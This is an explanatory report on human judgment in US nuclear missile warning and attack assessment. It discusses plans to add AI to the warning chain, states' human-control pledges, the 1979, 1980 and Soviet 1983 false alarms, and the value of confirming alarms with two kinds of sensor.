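# Keeping Dispersed Human Judgment in Automated Nuclear Warning and Assessment

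## What do machines and people each do when a missile warning comes in?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, facilities and equipment a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. The American version is old and sprawling. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite estimates of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. Together, these systems must alert the president to an attack, connect him with his advisers, and carry any order he gives to the forces.

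Software already turns raw signals from satellites and radars into tracks on a screen, and the US military now wants artificial intelligence to do more of this work, faster. But if a crew at a console, an officer in a command center and a general on a telephone line all start from the same computed answer, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. The alternative is dispersed judgment, in which several people in different posts assess the evidence separately. Whether organizations can maintain this as the machines improve depends first on who does what now.

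Warning can be tactical or strategic. Tactical warning is evidence that missiles are already in flight, which leaves minutes to act. Strategic warning is evidence that an adversary is preparing to attack, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, and it leaves hours, days or weeks. (Saltini and colleagues also use "strategic warning" for the detection of a missile launch.) Tactical warning passes through a fixed chain of sensors, computers and command posts.

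### From satellite to president

Satellites with infrared sensors usually detect a large rocket first, from the heat it gives off. The main American constellation is the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects SBIRS to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. Large ground radars detect the missiles once they have climbed into view. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the short routes over the pole, and others in Massachusetts and California cover launches from submarines off the coasts. No person judges anything at this stage, though people decided years earlier where to put the radars and how sensitive to make the sensors.

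The signals then have to be processed. The sensors produce far more data than anyone could look at, so software searches it for signs of a launch, a ballistic trajectory or some other unusual movement. The people downstream ordinarily never see the data that the software filters out, which makes it much harder for a crew to question the absence of an alert than to question one they receive.

If the processed signal passes a threshold that people set in advance, for heat or for the shape of a trajectory, the system raises an alert automatically, without anyone deciding on that particular alert. Published accounts differ on what it takes to trigger one. According to Saltini and colleagues, a US alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, for example a satellite and then a radar. This is a form of dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different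 physical principles should confirm an attack. Hays also treats the rule as a requirement, yet he writes that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Both accounts could be right if officers pass word upward before the formal condition is met, but much of the detail is classified.

The alert then reaches a warning center, a continuously staffed post where people first enter the chain, receiving sensor data and judging whether an attack is under way. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the raw feeds. By the time staff look at their screens, software has computed each missile's trajectory, probable point of impact and time left, and has compared the tracks with intelligence databases to estimate whether the alert is genuine. Saltini and colleagues place analysts and commanders in the loop "to verify automated outputs", and they describe senior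 officials checking an alert against further sources, such as radar aircraft, before going on. They also concede that, because time is so short, preconfigured software does much of the calculation and flags what is most urgent.

The crew and its commanders must give the president an attack assessment, which is a judgment of whether the warning is real and how large the attack is. Part of that is arithmetic, which the machine does better. For the rest, people have to ask whether a second sensor is reporting the same thing or a second display is showing the same data, whether someone is running a test, and whether an adversary would begin a nuclear war with so few missiles when there is no crisis. People asked questions of this kind during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Public descriptions give little detail about this part of the work. Hays describes the radars site by site but has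 little on what a crew member at a console weighs, and there is little public documentation of how many people examine the data separately.

The warning centers pass the matter to a series of conferences held over secure lines. Hays describes three stages. Threat conferences assess the early warning data, missile attack conferences coordinate a response as the signs of a launch grow stronger, and execution conferences oversee the sending of orders. Participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Each conference follows a script. The 1979 false alarm led to a threat conference but did not reach the later stages. A conference probably adds fewer independent judgments than it has participants, since most of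 them presumably hear an assessment and do not examine the sensor data themselves.

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Software sets out options and their consequences for him, and once he has decided, it helps compose the coded message to the forces. The warning matters more if he intends to launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike before the incoming warheads land. US documents often call this launch under attack, although Hays uses that name for a launch after the first detonations. Launching on a mistaken warning would start a war by mistake, which the president could avoid by riding out the attack before responding. The US government deliberately leaves open whether it would launch on warning or wait. For a launch on warning, every step so far has to fit within the missiles' flight time, which Hays puts at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for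 an intercontinental attack. The steps form what engineers call a critical path, in which each step must wait for the one before, so a delay in any of them delays the decision.

The best-known rules requiring more than one person apply later, at the launch stage. Under the two-person rule, two authorized operators must each confirm and act before a critical step in a launch can go ahead, and split-knowledge arrangements keep any one person from holding all the information needed. These operators check that an order is authentic but have no part in judging whether the attack that prompted it was real.

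### Why a person at the console may not be a check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems because the machine did not flag them. For example, a writer who relies on a spelling checker may accept a wrong correction because the program proposed it, or send off "form" where she meant "from" because the program did not underline it. She would catch both errors by reading the page. In a warning center, the same bias can lead people to accept a false alert or overlook a missile that the software failed to mark.

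Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects the tendency to grow in a crisis, when time is short, the data are ambiguous and stress is extreme. He is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is warning about a technology he wanted the military to adopt. His article is an argument and reports no measurements.

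Adding more people does not solve the problem if they all rely on the same output. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail from one shared cause. If three officers in turn accept the same faulty track, that is a common-mode failure, even though all three were at their posts and followed the procedure.

### AI in the chain in late 2026

The clearest official statement of American intentions is STRATCOM's March 2025 posture statement to the Senate, the command's regular written account of its condition and needs. In the passage Hays reproduces, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, promised to use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing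 a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Saltini and colleagues note that this was the first posture statement with a section on AI and NC3, and that Cotton called AI central to modernization, for processing data, sharing it with allies and supporting decisions.

This describes a plan and does not establish that AI was already in use in the warning chain. Cotton wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear architecture, which implies that the gap still existed. He also said the command needed data scientists with the right expertise.

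Accounts differ on how far adoption has gone since. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought indirect integration through neighboring systems was "all but certain". Saltini and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They rely largely on agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let government nuclear laboratories test their models, but testing a language model at Los Alamos is very different from connecting one to a missile warning center. They also infer that a Navy data link will probably incorporate AI, although its manufacturer does not mention any. They acknowledge that they have "connected the dots" from unclassified literature.

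Evidence that appeared soon after Shanahan's article also complicates his claim. On September 23, 2025, the US Space Force accepted new missile-warning software for operational use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). The software is part of FORGE, a program that Hays lists among the efforts to modernize NC3. An executive at SciTec, the contractor, said that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this had dramatically increased the system's sensitivity, so crews could detect more and stealthier threats sooner. That is a contractor's description of its own product, and "AI/ML" can mean anything from a modest statistical classifier to a large neural network. Still, if the description is even roughly accurate, machine learning is already used in signal processing, before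 any person has looked at the data. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what each writer counts as AI.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The tool would merge video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It must display new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It must also give each alert a confidence score and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows".

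The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, gives the usual distinction between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop", which comes from autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's authorization before it engages a target. With a human on the loop, the system does not wait for authorization, but a person can step in to stop an action. In an automated workflow, the output goes straight to another machine. The Defense Innovation Unit wants one product to support all three, with displays for operators and direct machine-to-machine links for automated command and control. How much a person judges would then depend on a setting the user can change later.

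The five seconds cover the machine's work, not the time an analyst gets to think. Some of the other requirements could help a skeptical analyst. The office wants transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, and an analyst would need both to trace the conclusion back to the evidence. But the office also wants patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", and an analyst can hardly take a pattern that no analyst could have found and confirm it independently in seconds.

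Any link between this tool and nuclear warning is an inference. The office describes the tool's job as handling space and missile threats in general, and Military Times covered it in the context of missile defense, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The inference is reasonable because the same kinds of radar and satellite data inform nuclear attack assessment, and American systems often serve both missile defense and nuclear warning.

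Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, said in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. Some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is more reassuring about launch systems than about warning, because strategic warning comes from intelligence analysis. Shanahan worries most that AI in such neighboring systems will shape what leaders believe without their knowing it.

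Hays argues that well-designed AI could also aid human judgment by making warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for longer conferences among more decision makers. Judgment would then be more dispersed, but only if someone chose to use the saved minutes for deliberation, whereas Cotton promised to accelerate decisions.

### What the pledges cover

The Arms Control Association has collected statements by seven nuclear-armed states about keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The main ones follow.

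| State | Occasion | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | National report for the 2026 review conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
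| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | National report for the 2026 review conference | Human judgment to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Submission in response to a UN resolution on military AI | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

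Most of this wording concerns the decision to use the weapons. The American, British and French wording also covers at least some of the assessment before that decision, because the assessment is part of "informing" it. Pakistan has endorsed a 2024 international document that uses the same phrase. In the 2025 defense act, Congress wrote only about human action in carrying out the president's decision.

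None of the quoted commitments, including the broader formula, specifies how many people should assess the evidence, whether they should do so separately, or whether they should see the data or only the computed result. One analyst who glances at a screen and approves what is on it would arguably satisfy them all. There is also no agreed definition, and the Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear states are holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Shanahan adds that the 2022 joint paper does not mention AI, and that the US State Department included the same sentence in a draft of its declaration on military AI but dropped it from the final version.

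A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that ruling out machine control of the arsenal does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) similarly argues that international efforts on military AI do not deal adequately with decision-support software.

### Four measures

Four organizational measures could give the word "human" more content at the assessment stage. Each has an established home in another field.

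- A parallel analyst cell is a second team that assesses the same question without seeing the first team's answer. Intelligence agencies have set rival teams to work on the same evidence in this way.
- Formal dissent gives a doubter standing. Its usual form is a dissent channel, a protected official route for telling senior officials that a judgment or policy is wrong; the US State Department has had one since 1971. Intelligence agencies also require structured analytic techniques, set procedures such as weighing rival hypotheses, which force analysts to look for the case against their own view.
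- Re-derivation means reaching a judgment from the underlying data before seeing the machine's conclusion, or without using it. In medicine, a radiologist may read a scan first and only then switch on the computer's marks.
- A staffing floor is a rule that sets the fewest qualified people who must be on duty. Regulators impose such rules on reactor control rooms and airliner cockpits.

It is unclear who first suggested any of these four measures for nuclear warning, so it is safest to treat them all as borrowings. Most published proposals for AI in nuclear operations are of a different kind. Shanahan wants studies that trace where AI influences nuclear decisions, rigorous red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), and disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance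 of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use, and for independent audits. Such steps would help leaders learn where the software is and how it fails, but they would not have a second person examine the data during an alert, which is the purpose of the four measures.

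## How were the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 caught?

Four American command posts received and judged missile warnings in 1979. The main one, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was the warning center of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command. Another was at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. After a run of false alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced how data reached each post.

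The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors, including the northern radars that would track intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analyzed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC facing a submarine attack therefore had two displays, one showing data directly from the sensors and one showing NORAD's results. In an intercontinental attack, he could still see the satellite data directly but depended on NORAD for the northern radar tracks.

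### How often the posts conferred

Any ambiguous warning led to a conference at one of three main levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference among themselves. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and allowed first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, which dealt with stray heat sources, changes to the sensors and other harmless events. The posts held another 78 to assess possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats, so a possible threat came up about twice a week over the 18 months. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and no one had ever convened a missile attack conference. Officers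 had a lot of practice dismissing alarms, which made them good at it but could also have made them careless.

These numbers were very different from the one President Carter had received two years earlier. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, presumably counting only the serious ones (Brzezinski, 1978). NORAD officials told the senators that faulty equipment might produce a false message two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

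Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, reported to him in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that Soviet forces had launched four submarine missiles in training on March 15, 1980, and that the computed track of one fanned out over Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom had also been on the line on October 3, 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he described NORAD repeating that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a higher call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense. The officer departed from that procedure,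 correctly, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

### November 9, 1979

The other two conferences dealt with attacks that existed only inside NORAD's computers. In November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated Soviet attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, the simulation was meant to run on an off-line backup system, but the simulated missiles appeared on the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion. Investigators spent four months on the question and could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

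The fullest early account of the 1979 alarm is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a packet for President Carter built around a memo by Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. By this account, the display at NORAD showed a mass raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and the staff could not tell at once that it was false. They began alerting other posts and verifying the data. NORAD's system had meanwhile sent the same warning automatically to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

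Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that a real mass attack could not have produced. Inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. In less than six minutes, the conference concluded that the attack was not real.

The same false picture appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same moment, so comparing their displays would not have exposed the error. The officers could reject the picture because data from the satellites and Pave Paws reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning center also contacted US radar sites, which confirmed that the radars were not detecting an attack.

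Published accounts contradict each other about what NORAD had concluded after eight minutes. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD had concluded by then that an "Attack Was Underway". According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and after eight NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. Documents from the time support the Foundation's account. According to Brown, the conference took under six minutes to find that the attack was spurious. Nobody then called a missile attack conference, which would have been the next step if NORAD had believed the attack was real. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

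The headline is therefore probably a mistake, and NORAD's phrasing may explain it. Its commander reported an "assessed confidence" in an attack, which was "no" in all seven alarms that Brzezinski listed in 1978. Someone retelling the story could easily drop the "no". The gap between six minutes and eight may only be the time between the conference's finding and NORAD's formal statement.

Accounts also differ on what the forces did. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense. Brown told Carter that the military activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no higher alert for any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, however, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association,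 says both forces were on full alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown's version deserves more weight because he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks, had access to the commands' records, and admitted other errors in the same memo, although he had an interest in making the episode sound contained. Some later writers may have mixed in the events of June 1980, when bomber crews did go to their planes.

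### June 3 and 6, 1980

The 1980 fault occurred further along the chain. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device that prepared them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The errors affected different posts at different times. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it did not show the errors, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out.

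A first burst on May 28 lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The next came at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3. The timings below come from Hart and Goldwater's account and from *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), which is Brown's memo to Carter.

| Time after first false display | Events on June 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines |
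| 18 seconds | The number increases, and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber crews to their planes to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen begins to show 2,020 missiles attributed to the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterward | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
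| 32 minutes | The Pentagon ends the threat assessment conference that followed |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers telephoned NORAD soon after the first missiles appeared on their displays, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different posts varied widely. The officers could check the sensors at a glance because the direct sensor indications were on the same boards as the computer's output.

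Separate displays helped officers catch the fault, but partly by luck, because the chip garbled each post's messages differently. If it had sent every post the same plausible number, only NORAD's screens would have differed from the rest, and the officers would have had to rely mainly on the direct sensor data, as they did in 1979.

Forces began to move before anyone had established whether the warning was real. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, and Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that it therefore had to raise the bombers' readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning later proved. By his account, the right people recognized the data as false within two or three minutes. Yet the formal process ran for half an hour, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The Pentagon officer called the threat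 assessment conference partly to end the alert and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The president's airborne command post also taxied into position at Andrews but stayed on the ground.

On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and different false numbers appeared at the Pentagon and the alternate center. Engineers had installed software after June 3 to prevent a recurrence, but it failed. SAC again sent crews to their planes, and after two minutes the duty officers held a missile display conference. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC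 ended its alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, noted that the command posts had this time kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

### The separate test facility and other remedies

After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. But test data passed as real twice the following March. On March 5, during tests of a new Pave Paws radar, a computer classified a simulated target as real. On March 6, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, acting on a mistaken order, set a switch wrongly. Both times the people involved recognized the error at once, and no forces reacted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) explains that a NORAD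 general was watching each test, and that on the second day all users had been told of the test and had an open voice line. The technical barrier between test and real data had failed, but people who knew that a test was running could interpret what they saw.

NORAD officials had wanted a separate computer for testing before the November alarm, but the government refused it for lack of funds. After the alarms, officials got the necessary approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, according to Hart and Goldwater. The new test facility, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, began limited operation on September 29, 1980. Engineers could then test changes to the warning system there instead of on equipment connected to live displays.

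The June failures led to other changes:

- NORAD gave its line-checking messages a new format that contained no missile counts, and added checks to make sure that outgoing messages matched the data behind them.
- NORAD's command post got a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent a real missile warning.
- The posts kept voice circuits open continuously, so that officers could ask each other what they were seeing.
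- SAC's duty officer, who had previously alerted the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack, was now in most conditions to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first.

The last of these changes gave a person a specific comparison to make before forces moved. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), describes a related rule under which SAC would wait for a sufficient statement of confidence from NORAD or direct sensor data.

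As another remedy, NORAD switched to its backup computer, and Brown assured Carter that all the posts would then receive the same information. This would prevent a repeat of the confusion in June, but it would also remove one of the signs officers had used to recognize the fault. Whether the change was worthwhile depended on keeping the direct sensor data separate.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged that the test facility should prevent errors like that of 1979, and that the new messages and procedures should prevent errors like those of 1980. False events were still occurring by 1985, according to GAO's testimony that year, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. The GAO also listed among the system's problems that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically.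 An engineer would see these differences as a source of error, but an officer comparing two screens might learn something from them.

### September 26, 1983

The Soviet alarm is harder to reconstruct, because the public account comes largely from interviews that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, gave years later. Shortly after midnight, computers at a warning center south of Moscow reported that satellites had detected a missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

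Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted a satellite system that was still new. He also said that operators who examined the satellite images told him they could see no missiles, although the rules gave priority to the computer's result. If he remembered correctly, these operators did something close to re-derivation, though they worked from the same satellites, so they could not have caught every fault in the sensors.

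Ground radars pick up missiles minutes later than satellites do, so the radar crews' failure to find any could confirm Petrov's report but could hardly have prompted it. He had to commit himself before that confirmation arrived. The usual story of one man defying a machine is right that he was the one who had to decide what to report, but it leaves out the image operators and the radar crews. No public account of who saw what, or of what Soviet forces did meanwhile, compares with Brown's memos.

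### Near disaster, or a system that worked?

American officials were largely reassured. Brown wrote in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously, and in 1980 that there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had not been close to nuclear war. In their view, people had correctly evaluated the false information the electronics produced.

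Others think the 1979 error came close to disaster. UPI (2019) called it "a nearly catastrophic blunder", and Kimball ranks it among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, argues that the design of the command system was at fault, though officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual. He also thinks the outcome might have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A missile test at the wrong moment was quite possible, since Soviet training launches led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980, between the two computer failures. Reporters at the time asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with one of their own, and a US defense official would not rule it out.

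The most alarming account comes from Robert Gates, a former National Security Council aide and later secretary of defense, who was recalling what another man had told him. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates these calls to November 9, 1979, and Kimball to June 3, 1980. The June date fits somewhat better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the faulty chip produced numbers made of twos and zeros, although 250 does not fit that pattern. If the account and the June date are right, the White House was still hearing about an all-out attack after the command posts had begun to doubt it.

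The officials are right that, in each American case, officers compared the alarm with other evidence and rejected it within minutes. But "no chance" is a much stronger claim. The officers had intact sensor data and, in June, numbers that made no sense. In 1979 relations with Moscow were also calm enough for people to be skeptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. None of the alarms tested how officers would respond to a coherent false attack during a crisis, or with the direct sensor lines down.

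Officials also worried that a real attack might be missed. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by "complacency" about handling false alarms. The controllers had seemed confused even after deciding that the June data were false, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Hart and Goldwater also doubted that checklists could cover every case, and asked whether controllers had enough training to balance a checklist against their own judgment.

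They wanted a single commander to manage the warning system's resources, which several commands then shared. But they recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from that of responding, so that SAC, which would respond with its bombers and missiles, would not also judge the warnings. They found no one who disagreed, but acknowledged that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

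## What does requiring two kinds of sensor protect against?

In 1979 and 1980, computers falsely indicated missile attacks, and officers rejected the warnings because satellites and radars had detected no missiles. This check is strongest when the sensors respond to different physical signals, which is the purpose of dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite can detect a missile only while its rocket motor is burning, while a radar detects echoes from an object in flight whether or not anything is burning. The radars respond later than the satellites, and Hart and Goldwater expected Pave Paws to detect submarine-launched missiles several minutes before the northern radars detected intercontinental ones.

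Each kind of sensor also has its own sources of error. Peter Hayes (2026), director of the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, examined a redacted copy of STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (He is not the Hays who wrote the Federation of American Scientists study.) STRATCOM listed the aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise that sensors must distinguish from a launch, and conceded that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but it gives a radar no echo like a missile's. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit gives a good radar echo but has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

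Adding sensors of the same kind does not protect against error in the way that using two kinds does. For regional missile warning, the instruction rates satellite coverage green only if two satellites can view the whole area from different angles. The two views help crews locate and identify a missile, but both satellites detect infrared, so a heat source that produces a false reading in one may do the same in the other.

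### Is it a binding rule?

Some writers treat dual phenomenology as a condition for retaliation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two sources "must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before launching a retaliatory strike".

Official documents are more cautious. Hart and Goldwater called the two-sensor requirement a "critical design feature" that provides a cross-check on ambiguous data. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* describes two independent sources, working on different physical principles, as a way to ensure "the highest possible assessment credibility". It adds that an attack assessment combines sensor information with the NORAD commander's judgment of whether that information is valid. The handbook calls itself "neither authoritative nor directive".

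The firmest wording is in Space Operations Command's *HQ Space Delta 4* (2022), a mandatory directive for the unit that operates the warning satellites and radars. It describes the satellites and radars as "separate and distinct systems" and states that the outputs of either "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning", meaning warning of a missile attack on the country. But this sentence describes the unit's mission and does not require anyone to hold back a report until the second sensor responds.

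STRATCOM's instruction defines warning coverage as the system's ability to detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles with both kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology). It rates infrared and radar separately, with green for coverage of at least 75% of the threat area, red for less than 25%, and yellow in between. The instruction may have been superseded since 2011.

Dual phenomenology is therefore a design principle, a standard for rating the system and a condition for high confidence. These official passages do not bar NORAD from reporting a probable attack, or the president from acting, on evidence from only one kind of sensor, though a classified order might. For regional attacks, the military openly accepts weaker evidence because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Commanders there have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts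 more false reports. The same satellites serve both regional and national warning, and Hayes worries that a regional error could now spread quickly through a centralized system.

### When one kind of sensor is gone

Hart and Goldwater assumed that missiles from submarines could destroy much of the ground-based sensor network early in an attack. As a backup for satellite data, the Space Force had six mobile units in Colorado in 2022 that could deploy and process warnings and reports of nuclear explosions on their own. Space Operations Command lists no mobile equivalent for the large radars, so infrared data would probably outlast radar data.

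STRATCOM's instruction provides for a "contingency mission" if both main satellite processing sites fail, with rules set in advance for releasing reports. The passages Hayes reproduces include no rule on whether one surviving kind of sensor would be enough for a high-confidence assessment.

A strict two-sensor rule would let an attacker block an American launch on warning by destroying the radars. A rule that lapsed when the radars failed would remove the safeguard just when people were most frightened. The loss of a radar could be evidence of attack, especially if satellites also detected a nuclear explosion at the site, but a power failure can also disable a radar.

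### What a second alarm is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of real rates. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, each kind of sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and both almost always detect a real attack. A billion days would then include about 1,000 attacks and a million false satellite alarms. If an officer has only a satellite alarm to go on, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore about one in a thousand, or 0.1%.

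Suppose the radar raises an alarm as well. If the two kinds of sensor err independently, a false radar alarm will coincide with one in a thousand of the million false satellite alarms. That makes 1,000 false double alarms, compared with 1,000 real attacks, so the chance that a double alarm means a real attack is about 50%.

But suppose that 1% of the false satellite alarms also appear on the radar display from a shared cause, such as a test message that enters both streams. This adds 10,000 false double alarms, for a total of about 11,000. Only 1,000 of the 12,000 double alarms are now real, so the chance that a double alarm means an attack falls to about 8%.

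The table repeats the calculation for larger shared fractions and for a crisis in which the daily chance of attack has risen to one in 10,000.

| What the officer has | Chance of attack, calm period | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two alarms, errors independent | 50% | 99% |
| Two alarms, 1% of errors shared | 8% | 90% |
| Two alarms, 10% of errors shared | 1% | 50% |
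| Two alarms, all errors shared | 0.1% | 9% |

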